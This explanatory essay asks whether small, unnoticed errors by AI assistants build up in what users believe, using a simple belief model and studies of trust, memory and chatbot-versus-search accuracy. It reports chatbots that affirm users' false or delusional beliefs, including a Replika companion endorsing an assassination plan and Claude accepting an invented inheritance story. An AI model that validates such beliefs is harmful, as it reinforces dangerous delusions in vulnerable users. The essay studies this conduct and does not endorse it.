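# Do small, unnoticed errors by AI assistants build up in what people believe?

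## What belief drift means and how small errors would add up

Belief drift is a gradual shift in a person's beliefs away from the truth, caused by many small errors rather than one striking falsehood. Whether AI assistants cause it has become a practical question because many people now look things up by asking ChatGPT or reading the AI-written summary above Google's search results. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how people respond to personalised chatbots over repeated sessions, cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported daily AI use. Most of the answers these people get are right. Nobody appears to have measured how the wrong ones affect factual beliefs over months, so researchers who write about belief drift rely largely on related evidence.

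Suppose a person asks an assistant twenty small factual questions a day, such as when a museum opened, how long cooked rice keeps, or what a warning light on the dashboard means. They check almost none of the answers, since checking would take longer than asking and no single answer seems important. Suppose also that about two of the twenty answers are wrong. The person may use the wrong answers, and forgets most of them by evening but remembers a few. Half a year later, they hold some number of false beliefs, cannot tell which of their beliefs are false, and in many cases no longer remember where they learned them.

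The errors that matter here are low-salience errors, meaning wrong details (such as a date, dose, cause or name) that nothing in the answer or its consequences draws attention to. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 article that first ran in The New York Times, gives an example. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Nothing about "1987" looks odd, and a tourist who believes it will probably never find out that it is wrong. The article also describes an error that did get noticed. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death. A headline just below the overview mentioned the mystery surrounding that death. Without the headline, Punwasi might well have believed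 the overview. An error's salience depends on what surrounds it as much as on how wrong it is. Salience also doesn't indicate how much is at stake, since a wrong dose can look as ordinary as a wrong date.

### How drift differs from its neighbours

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) describe something close to this, which they call "careless speech". They mean confident, plausible text that is subtly wrong, incomplete, based on one-sided sources or missing any indication of uncertainty, and they think it a greater risk to knowledge than obvious hallucinations. When ChatGPT fabricated reports of sexual harassment by a law professor, there was a victim, an identifiable statement and a body of defamation law to apply, none of which exists for a wrong museum date. Belief drift is narrower than careless speech because it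 covers only false claims. An answer that is merely incomplete may mislead, but it is hard to score, and Wachter and colleagues concede that the harms they have in mind are not easy to measure.

Deliberate persuasion differs from drift because someone is trying to change a particular belief. Persuasion researchers typically ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, let them talk to a model instructed to change their minds, and then ask again, as Jones, Wong and colleagues explain in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). With drift, no one is trying to make the tourist believe 1987. Drift is harder to study because the errors are scattered across whatever a person happened to ask, and researchers don't know in advance which beliefs to test.

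Belief drift is also different from deskilling, in which people get worse at a task they have handed over. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the long-term effects of chatbots into socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic and clinical ones. It classes deskilling as cognitive, and changes in opinions and beliefs as epistemic. Someone can forget how to find their way around a city without holding any false beliefs about its streets. The two can interact, because a person out of practice at checking will let more errors through.

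Belief offloading, a more recent idea, partly overlaps with drift. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, require three things for it: the person adopts a belief because of what the system wrote, acts or reasons on it, and keeps doing so later and in other settings. The belief may be true. They exclude plain look-ups, which they class as ordinary cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head to save mental effort. Drift concerns those look-ups. The paper's examples are more serious than museum dates. In one, a user asks for help wording a complaint to a partner and comes away convinced that the partner does not respect them. The paper's point that beliefs support other beliefs also applies to drift. A person who takes an assistant's word on which news sources are reliable will later form beliefs from those sources without consulting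 the assistant.

(The beliefs in question are people's. Some researchers use "belief drift" for the model's side of the conversation, as *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) does for shifts in what GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet state as material piles up in their context.)

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) offers the broadest framing. It defines "accumulative AI risk" as risk that develops through the repetition, order, persistence or feedback of interactions that may each be acceptable on their own. It is a position paper that reasons by analogy with social media, and it expressly does not assume that repeated AI use does harm. The paper gives three reasons why such harm would be hard to see: no single moment attracts notice, the harm is hard to attribute to the assistant when a user has many other influences,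 and measuring it means choosing an outcome, a baseline and a duration. The paper also insists that accumulation is "more than a count of small failures", because a repeated answer can gain credibility and a later answer can correct an earlier one. A count is still the natural place to begin, and one can then ask what would have to be true for accumulation to be more than that.

### What psychology contributes

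Three lines of research, all older than chatbots, bear on what happens to a wrong detail once someone has read it.

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a statement truer because one has encountered it before. In the usual experiment, people first see statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate how true those statements and some new ones seem. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 such studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raised truth ratings by an average of a little over a third of a standard deviation.

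The misinformation effect is a change in what people remember of an event after they receive false information about it. According to *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, researchers have replicated it in hundreds and possibly thousands of studies, mostly by having participants witness an event, giving them a false detail about it, and then asking them what they remember.

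Memory conformity is the social version, in which a person takes someone else's account of an event into their own memory after talking about it. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* gives the example of a witness who saw a grey coat, heard a fellow witness call it brown, and testifies that it was brown. *Recounting a Common Experience* cites an experiment in which 71% of witnesses who had talked to a co-witness reported items they could not have seen. The paper also notes that such talk can remove errors. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI assistants, because an assistant is not a fellow witness and most everyday questions are about facts for which the user has no memory to distort.

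### A simple model

A stock-and-flow model follows a quantity by what enters it and what leaves it, as one might follow the water in a bath with the tap running and the drain open. Here the stock is F, the number of false beliefs that a person holds because of the assistant:

dF/dt = n·e·(1 − c)·a − d·F

The left side is the daily change in F. On the right, n is the number of claims the person encounters per day, e is the error rate, c is the share of errors the person notices, a is the share of claims the person retains as beliefs, and d is the fraction of beliefs lost each day through forgetting and correction. The model is an illustration. Two of the values below are partly based on measurements, and the rest are guesses that readers can replace.

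Let n be 20, as in the opening case. This is heavy use. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and that only about a quarter of the messages sought information. The total works out to fewer than four messages a day per user. But n counts claims, not questions, and one reply may contain half a dozen claims.

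We can set e at 0.09, based on a test of Google's AI Overviews. Oumi, an AI start-up, ran 4,326 factual questions through them for the article on their accuracy and found 91% of the answers right in February 2026. Google objects that the questions do not resemble real searches. An error rate can be measured per answer or per claim. The two rates are nearly the same for short questions about a single fact, but if a reply contains ten claims, each with an independent 9% chance of being wrong, there is a 61% chance that at least one is wrong.

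We can set c to 0.15, because Stevens Institute of Technology reported that learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's errors, even though they could check the answers and could earn a small bonus. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it. The experiment is close to a seeded-error study, in which researchers put known errors in an assistant's answers and later test what users believe.

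Neither a = 0.10 (one claim in ten sticks) nor the half-life of 90 days (by which time half of the beliefs acquired on a given day are gone) is based on measurement. Some false details last longer than 90 days. In *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013) slipped a fictional event into interviews with soldiers who had served in Afghanistan. The soldiers said at the time that they had not experienced it, but seven months later 26% reported that they had.

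Twenty claims a day at an error rate of 0.09 give 1.8 wrong claims. The person notices 15% of these, which leaves 1.53. One in ten of those sticks, so the inflow is 0.153 new false beliefs a day, or roughly one a week. A half-life of 90 days means that d is 0.693 ÷ 90, or about 0.0077, so the person loses a little under 0.8% of their false beliefs each day. At first F grows by nearly the full inflow, because there are few false beliefs to lose. The daily loss rises with F until it equals the inflow, and F levels off at 0.153 ÷ 0.0077, or about 20 false beliefs.

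The same equation, without the noticing term, describes true beliefs. New ones form at 20 × 0.91 × 0.10 = 1.82 a day, and their number levels off near 236.

| Time since first use | False beliefs held | True beliefs held | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 | 49 | 7.8% |
| 90 days | 10 | 118 | 7.8% |
| 180 days | 15 | 177 | 7.8% |
| 1 year | 19 | 222 | 7.8% |
| Eventual level | 20 | 236 | 7.8% |

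A person in this position would know that the assistant is sometimes wrong, but would not feel deceived. In the survey behind *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to mark how reliable a chatbot's answers are, 81% of people said they had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. The person in the model would say the same, having noticed eight of the 54 errors they met in that time and missed the other 46.

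### A growing count and a constant share

The last column of the table contains the result that matters most. The number of false beliefs rises for months, while their share of everything the person has learned from the assistant sits near 8% from the first day to the last. The reason is visible if one divides the false beliefs by the total:

false share = e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)]

In this model, the share of beliefs that are false depends only on the error rate and the noticing rate, because the number of claims, the retention rate, the half-life and the time elapsed cancel out. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If the claims they met grew in proportion, the model's eventual count would be 30 false beliefs instead of 20, and about 354 true ones instead of 236, so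 the false share would stay at about 8%. At an error rate of 15%, which Oumi found for the same Google product in October 2025, the share would be 13%.

Over six months, a person can gain more false beliefs every month while the share of what they have learned that is true stays at 92%. Citing only the number of false beliefs or only the share that is true therefore doesn't show whether drift is occurring in a sense worth worrying about. The false share grows only if something affects false beliefs differently from true ones.

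False beliefs might outlast true ones. If false beliefs had a half-life of 180 days while true ones kept theirs at 90, the share of beliefs that are false would start near 8% and climb past 14%. This could happen because people often fail at source monitoring, which is working out where a remembered piece of information came from. Someone who has forgotten that a claim came from the assistant cannot discount it on later learning that the assistant is weak on that subject. Even a correction may not fully work, because of the continued influence effect, in which false information goes on affecting people's reasoning after someone has corrected it. But the most obvious consideration suggests that false beliefs would fade faster, since people forget both kinds and correction, when it works, removes only the false ones. If correction cut the half-life of false beliefs to 45 days, the false share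 would fall towards 4%.

People who use AI assistants might see the same claims repeated more often. Repetition strengthens belief in true claims too, so it raises the share of false beliefs only if errors recur more often than correct answers do. The Miami Herald article notes that Google's system can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart. An error of that sort may well not recur, while one that the system produces every time will. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, an experiment with 4,947 participants, found that repetition raised belief considerably more when most of the surrounding statements were true than when most were false. A repeated error would therefore gain the most belief when it comes from a mostly accurate assistant, though repeated truths would gain as well.

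Or early experience might weaken later checking. Participants in *Tailored to you* rated the chatbot as more competent with each session. If confidence grows beyond what the assistant's accuracy justifies, the result is overreliance, which means accepting its answer when it is wrong. Calibrated trust instead rises and falls with how accurate the assistant has been. Jones and colleagues found that people achieved it only with ground-truth feedback, when they learned soon after acting on an answer whether it had been right. In the model, losing vigilance makes little difference to someone who already notices only 15% of errors. If they stopped noticing altogether, their false share would rise from 7.8% to 9%, the error rate itself. The effect is larger for a careful user who catches half of all errors, whose false share would rise from 4.7% to 7.8% if they came to notice only 15%.

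Guingrich and colleagues stress that beliefs depend on other beliefs. Suppose that each false belief leads its holder to one new false conclusion every 180 days. The number of false beliefs then levels off near 71 instead of 20, and if each led to new conclusions faster than about one every 130 days, the number would not level off at all. But true beliefs also lead to true conclusions, and if they do so at the same rate, the share of beliefs that are false again stays the same.

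### Where the three views part

There are three broad views about the effects of the assistants' errors. They differ less over the form of this model than over its parameter values and what to compare the result with.

Some people think unchecked errors build up. They expect c to fall as people grow used to an assistant, and false beliefs to persist because nothing in daily life exposes them. Sceptics reply that e is falling as the systems improve, and that people tend to notice errors that matter. For example, if an assistant suggests the wrong setting for turning off a warning light, the user will see that the light is still on.

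Another view is that users end up better informed overall. Whether they do depends on the comparison source, which is whatever the person would have used without the assistant, such as a web search, a friend or a guess. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that Oumi's test doesn't show whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results. Suppose that without the assistant the same person would have met only ten claims a day, because searching is more work, but only 5% of them would have been wrong. With everything else as before, that person ends up with between five and six false beliefs and about 123 true ones. Using the assistant instead gives them about 14 more false beliefs and 113 more true ones. The false share of their beliefs is then 8% instead of 4%, but they have nearly twice as many true beliefs.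 The model can't show whether that leaves them better or worse informed, because the answer depends on what the beliefs are for, and one wrong belief about a dose might matter more than a hundred correct ones about museum dates.

The comparison also affects what counts as moving "away from the truth". A tourist who would otherwise have guessed that the Marley museum opened in 1995 moves closer to the truth by accepting 1987, even though the model counts that belief as false. If another tourist correctly remembered 1986 but gave it up for 1987, that tourist has moved away from the truth. Only the second tourist's belief has drifted, but a count of false beliefs would include both.

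On the remaining view, the errors that many people share matter most. These are called correlated errors, and people receive them in the same form because they use the same few systems. The equation has no term for them, since it follows one person at a time. If a million people each hold twenty false beliefs, F is 20 for everyone, whether or not their lists overlap. When the lists are unrelated, mistakes in different directions partly cancel in any average, and friends can often correct one another. But if every list includes the same wrong date, 1987, asking a friend would only confirm it.

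## The view that unchecked errors build up

People who think that unchecked errors build up are making a claim about one person and one assistant, which would hold even if nobody else received the same wrong answers. Wachter and colleagues argue for it in terms of harm. A careless answer does immediate harm to anyone who forms a false belief from it, and slower harm to shared knowledge as people repeat and reuse such answers. Some psychiatrists have a similar idea. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, use "epistemic drift" for gradual, cumulative shifts in what feels true or plausible. They put it at the mild end of a spectrum that runs to delusions formed in long conversations with chatbots. According to *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), a user's beliefs can come adrift either because the chatbot's output is inaccurate or because it agrees with the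 user's own delusions. The argument about small errors needs only the inaccuracy. It goes like this:

1. An assistant that is usually right earns trust, and people extend that trust to all of its answers.
2. Its wrong answers read like its right ones, so people accept both.
3. Events rarely test everyday answers, so the wrong ones stay in place.
4. People use the answers they have accepted as premises for later questions and decisions.
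5. Their false beliefs therefore grow in number and lead to further false beliefs.

Suppose someone planting a ten-metre hedge asks an AI assistant how far apart the plants should go. The assistant says 90 centimetres, but the right spacing for that species is 45. The gardener then asks how many plants to buy, how much compost they need and what it will all cost. The assistant does the arithmetic correctly but uses the wrong spacing, so it answers 11 plants instead of 22, half the compost and half the cost. Three years later the hedge is thin, and the gardener blames the soil because they never learned that the spacing was wrong.

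### Why people stop watching

Morrin and colleagues treat an assistant's answers as testimony, to which a person gives more or less weight depending on how reliable the source seems. A simple version of their idea is:

new belief = w × answer + (1 − w) × earlier guess

A tourist would have guessed that the Marley museum opened in 1995, but the assistant says 1987. If the tourist gives the assistant's answer a weight of 0.9, their new estimate is just short of 1988. At a weight of 0.5, it is 1991. The argument depends on the tourist setting this weight, w, for the assistant as a source, before having any view about this date. Every right answer that raises w therefore also gives the assistant's wrong answers more influence.

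An assistant can also seem more reliable than it is, because people count the errors they miss as correct answers. In the stock-and-flow model, 9% of claims are wrong and the person notices 15% of those, so they notice errors in 1.35% of all claims. To that person, an assistant that is right 91% of the time seems right almost 99% of the time.

People worried about misplaced trust in machines before chatbots existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and the researchers recorded how often participants caught malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two every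 ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied.

The study compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and the steady condition included routines that were consistently poor. The result therefore suggests that people watch a machine less closely when its performance doesn't visibly change, rather than when it is reliable. This fits an assistant whose errors are thinly scattered and go unseen, because its performance looks steady to the user.

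When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures efficiently however reliable the routine was. This also supports the argument, because nearly everyone using an assistant is attending to something else too, as the gardener is to the hedge. The comparison with chatbots is still loose, though, because anyone who looked properly could see the simulator's malfunctions, whereas the gardener can't tell that "90 centimetres" is wrong just by looking at it.

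Experience may not help people notice errors much. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it. It also finds that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's bad advice or overlook what the aid fails to flag. If so, there is little reason to expect much from the small notices Wachter and colleagues collected, such as ChatGPT's warning that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts".

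### Answers that nothing tests

When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a biography of one of them in the style of a pirate, it got his birthplace wrong. He could see the mistake at once, but almost no other reader could have. Wachter and colleagues point out that language models rarely signal how confident an answer is, so readers can't tell a sound answer from a weak one by its wording. Morrin and colleagues cite an experiment in which longer answers made users more confident even though the extra material was no more accurate.

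Events could still expose the error, but only if the person acts on the answer, and the result comes soon and looks different depending on whether the answer was right. A museum date usually meets none of these conditions. With the hedge, the result comes too late. Food safety is worse, because someone who keeps cooked rice too long on an assistant's advice will usually come to no harm, and may take that as a sign that the advice was good. Most everyday answers are probably like these, but that is a guess, because none of the work described here measures how often events test an answer.

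Other people can test a belief that the user hasn't checked, if they hear about it. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* that people's sense of when to doubt themselves developed in slower, more social settings, where disagreement was easier to see. Conversations with an assistant are private and rarely involve much friction. They distinguish cognitive drift, a gradual change in beliefs and in how much evidence seems enough, from behavioural drift, a change in habits such as how often someone verifies an answer. A user who puts off checking carries that habit into the next conversation. This process would reduce the share of errors users notice over time, but the researchers offer it as a conjecture.

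Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, however, would dispute this argument. In their view, the risk is that a user's confidence can rise over many conversations without new evidence, and the user's questions can narrow, even if every answer is true. If they are right, counting errors misses much of the risk. Errors could still do harm, though, and a user who has stopped verifying answers is less able to catch them.

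### How an accepted answer becomes a premise

Guingrich and colleagues give the fullest account of what happens after someone accepts an answer. They define belief offloading as using a tool, another person or an institution, intentionally or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. They treat it as a special case of cognitive offloading. Someone who saves passwords on a computer offloads only information, but a belief is also a commitment, because people reason and act from it and can be asked to answer for it.

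The paper treats its three conditions as a sequence: uptake (adopting the belief), formation (acting or reasoning on it) and integration (keeping it and using it in other settings). Acting on a belief strengthens it and prompts further action, and by the end it feels like the person's own. The paper's example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries and is pointed to Waitrose, a rather posh supermarket. They keep shopping there and gradually come to see themselves as part of a posh crowd, though by their own values they would have chosen the cheaper ALDI. If the chatbot had only compared prices and quality at nearby shops, and the newcomer had then chosen ALDI, they would have offloaded only the search.

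The proposed consequence is a cascade, in which one wrong belief leads to others. Guingrich and colleagues borrow a model from psychology in which beliefs form a network with evidence and perceived social norms, and a change to one belief has more effect on those closely tied to it. They call offloading "non-basic" when someone bases a belief on an earlier offloaded one. The gardener's plant count was likewise based on an earlier belief about spacing, but that belief came from a plain look-up, which their definition excludes. The model also suggests a limit, because cascades should be largest when the first belief is central. Most low-salience errors probably concern peripheral beliefs, such as when a museum opened, on which few others depend.

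Even so, using answers as premises could make errors build up in a way that the simple model left out. In that model, the false share of a person's beliefs stayed level if true beliefs led to true conclusions as fast as false beliefs led to false ones. But many conclusions rest on several answers at once, and a single false answer may be enough to make them wrong. If 7.8% of accepted answers are false, as in the model, and the errors are independent, a conclusion that rests on three answers has a 22% chance of including a false one, and a conclusion that rests on five has a 33% chance. The false share could therefore be higher among a person's conclusions than among the answers they started from, even if false beliefs last no longer than true ones.

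Those percentages are upper limits on the share of conclusions that are wrong. A false premise can still lead to a true conclusion, and longer reasoning gives people more chances to notice something odd, as when someone at the nursery asks why anyone would plant a hedge so thinly. Guingrich and colleagues offer no measurements and say that the effects' size and direction remain empirical questions.

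### Hallucinating with an assistant

On a more radical account, the error becomes part of how the person thinks. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues in *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026) that people who rely on a chatbot to think, remember and tell stories about themselves can come to hallucinate "with" it. She objects to the usual picture, in which a chatbot hallucinates "at" us by producing a falsehood that we may or may not accept.

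The argument starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend across a person and the things they use. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook. They count the notebook as part of his memory. For Osler, the degree to which a tool is part of someone's thinking depends on how much they trust it, how easily they can reach it and how closely it fits them. A chatbot that stores past conversations can score highly on all three.

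Osler then imagines LLM-Otto, who asks his chatbot to remind him of his favourite places in New York. The list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist, and Otto wanders around Manhattan looking for it. If the chatbot also produced a picture of him there, he might begin to remember a visit. Osler holds that the false memory belongs to the process that spans Otto and the chatbot, just as his accurate memories do.

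Errors can also start with the user. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was suffering from psychosis, told his Replika chatbot companion that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot affirmed the belief and called the plan viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler thinks the chatbot was both a tool for planning and something like another person, whose agreement made a private delusion feel shared. In a less dramatic example, Claude was asked how to recover a huge inheritance that the user's mother had hidden in a Swiss vault, and it took the story as true and suggested what to do next. Osler argues that better fact-checking would not entirely prevent this, because a system cannot independently check most of what people tell it about their lives.

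LLM-Otto is a thought experiment, and Chail's case can't show how much the chatbot contributed. Morrin and colleagues caution that in most such cases the AI is better seen as one factor among several than as the sole cause, and that heavy use may be a symptom of a developing delusion. Neither example is much like a wrong museum date, but together they suggest how an ordinary error might survive. An assistant gives a wrong detail one week, and the next week the user includes it in a question as something they already know. An assistant that builds on whatever the user supplies will then build on the mistake. Osler doesn't test how often this happens, and an assistant that questioned the detail would keep the error from being carried forward.

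### What has to favour false beliefs

Researchers have seen people's confidence in a chatbot rise over repeated sessions, and have seen people miss most of its errors. Other parts of the argument are inferences, namely that events leave most everyday answers untested and that wrong answers often become premises. Nobody appears to have followed one wrong answer through the questions a person asked in later weeks.

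Even if untested errors stay in place, untested true beliefs do too, so this view also needs a reason why false beliefs would last longer. Work by Wachter and colleagues suggests one possible reason. They argue that models tend to fail where the correct answer is not the most common one in their training text. Such errors would match popular misconceptions, which the user will probably meet again elsewhere, but an invented birthplace would not be reinforced in this way.

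Weaker checking could also raise the share of beliefs that are false, though only slightly for someone who already misses most errors. In the simulator, attention had slipped within about 20 minutes. If people relax that quickly with an assistant, most of the decline in their checking would happen early rather than steadily over months.

Sceptics add that the systems are getting better. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think improvement makes the problem worse, because a more persuasive system makes it easier to mistake fluency for reliability. They use "epistemia" for a condition in which plausibility stands in for justification, and hold that it doesn't depend on error rates. They may be right about whether people have good reasons for their beliefs, but a lower error rate can reduce the number of false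 claims people accept even if they check less. Suppose the error rate falls from 9% to 3%. A user who noticed 15% of errors before the improvement accepted between seven and eight wrong claims in every hundred, and will now accept at most three, even if they stop checking. Only someone who had been catching more than two thirds of the errors could end up accepting more than before. Better systems could still increase the number of false beliefs if people asked them far more questions.

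### Accepting an answer and believing it

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that the errors have any lasting effect. The gardener accepted "90 centimetres" for as long as it took to order the plants, and may not remember the figure by spring. Guingrich and colleagues likewise distinguish uptake from integration, and they list as an open question whether anything measurable predicts that the first will lead to the second. They also cite the "Google effect", in which people don't bother to remember what they expect to be able to look up again. People who depend more on an assistant may therefore remember fewer of its errors.

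One reply is that people can keep believing a conclusion after they forget what it was based on. The gardener forgets the spacing but still believes that the soil is poor, and may spend years treating it. Another reply, drawn from Osler's account, is that a person who relies on an assistant doesn't need to remember the wrong figure, because they can ask again or the assistant can retrieve it from a saved conversation. The false belief would then persist in the person and assistant together, and a memory test taken without the assistant would miss it. This reply works only if the assistant repeats the error. If it gives the right spacing next time, the mistake may disappear.

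There is also evidence that conversations with an AI system can have a lasting effect on beliefs. Morrin and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which extended dialogues with a language model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But those dialogues were long arguments about a belief the person already held, whereas the gardener read a single number and moved on. The study of soldiers interviewed after serving in Afghanistan is closer to the gardener's situation because the false detail came up only in passing. A minority of the soldiers still reported it months later.

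## The view that assistants leave people better informed overall

People who think assistants leave users better informed compare assistants with the sources people would otherwise use. Without an assistant, the gardener might have asked a neighbour about the hedge spacing, opened the first search result, or guessed, and any of these could also have produced a wrong figure. People who hold this view also argue that assistants correct false beliefs people already hold, and that people are harder to mislead than those worried about accumulating errors assume.

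### Replacing a worse source

Suppose someone has 100 factual questions over a month. If they rely on search results and friends, they get a wrong answer an assumed 20% of the time. They notice 15% of these errors, as in the stock-and-flow model, and then find the right answer. They end up with 83 right answers and 17 wrong ones. If they instead ask an assistant with a 9% error rate and still notice and correct 15% of the errors, they end up with about 92 right and 8 wrong.

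Other people start from different habits:

| What the person does | Right | Wrong | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the old source, notices 15% of errors | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| Uses the old source, notices 70% of errors | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| Uses the old source for 30 questions only, notices 15% of errors | 25 | 5 | 70 |
| Asks the assistant everything, notices 15% of errors | 92 | 8 | 0 |

The careful person in the second row used to compare several pages and catch most of the mistakes. They are worse off after switching if the assistant's fluent answers lead them to check as little as everyone else. The break-even point is fairly high, though. Someone who will notice 15% of the assistant's errors is worse off only if they used to catch more than about 62% of the old source's errors.

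Without the assistant, the person in the third row said "I don't know" to 70 of the questions. With it, they hold three more false beliefs and 67 more true ones. On those 70 questions, they get about 12 right answers for each wrong one, so they lose only if a false belief does more than 12 times as much harm as a true one does good. That seems unlikely for museum dates but could easily be true for a medicine, because a person who knows that they don't know the dose will ask a pharmacist. The questions people leave open are also probably harder than average. If the assistant were wrong on 30% of them, the ratio would fall from 12 to just over two. Researchers have begun to test whether people with an assistant become less willing to say "I don't know".

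There is a little evidence that people check assistants less than other sources. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what they read, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. But chatbot users were less likely to follow the advice, so some unchecked answers went unused.

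Checking can also mislead people. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite five experiments on false news in which searching online to evaluate a false or misleading article made people 18–22% more likely to rate it as true. People who stop checking this way may lose less than the table implies.

### Assistants compared with web search

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has run some of the largest direct comparisons of chatbots and search engines. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 UK residents how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o,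 Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. On the topics they had researched, people believed the true statements more and the false ones less, and the change was almost identical in the two groups. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average and search users about 20.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse". That is true when the topics people researched are compared with those they didn't. Chatbots and web search had similar effects, but the estimate is imprecise. The estimated difference between them was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval is wide relative to the learning effect of 0.26, so either tool could still have a modest advantage.

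Assistants can leave people better informed overall even if they are only as accurate as search engines. If asking is quicker than searching, people will probably look up some things that they would otherwise have guessed at. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people in two nationally representative samples to ChatGPT, Google or no assistance, and asked them about US crime rates and vaccine safety. The ChatGPT users learned more than the unaided group and about as much as the Google users.

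In experiments with 10,462 participants, Melumad and Yun found that people learn less deeply from a chatbot. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, expected to find the same on debated topics such as whether schools should require uniforms. They had 194 people list arguments for and against, research the question with a chatbot or a search engine, and then list the arguments again. The chatbot users came up with about as many new arguments as the search users and explained their own positions about as well. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

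The results on effort are more consistent than those on confidence. In the experiments that Yazan and colleagues review, people using chatbots typically matched the accuracy of people using search engines, with fewer queries and less effort. But participants in one experiment stayed confident in a chatbot's answers even when their accuracy was low, and in another, people who had an AI to help with medical questions checked less and did worse than people without one. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's 2024 ballot measures. Its users answered in-depth questions better than people using a conventional digital guide, and were less overconfident.

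These experiments measured what people believed or could answer after using a tool. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared the tools themselves. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. According to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026), six chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%, and four search engines failed in 18 of 120 searches, or 15%. NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. This was generous to search engines, because someone could still have been misled by clicking a bad link on a mixed page.

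But the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the ordinary links. That complicates the case for assistants, since many people read those summaries without choosing to ask an AI. Google, whose summaries did better than Bing's, objected that questions like these are rare in normal use.

### Correcting what people already believe

The stock-and-flow model counts only the false beliefs that an assistant adds. A full account would subtract those the assistant removes, including ones the person picked up years earlier from someone else.

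The best-known evidence that AI can leave people better informed comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation lasting about eight minutes in total. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. About 27% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers found no significant rebound when they contacted participants again after ten days and after two months.

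Those are the figures as first published, and in 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the data behind them. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data archive, which the researchers posted in September 2026, describes 2,044 people in the main analyses and still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, told Retraction Watch for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

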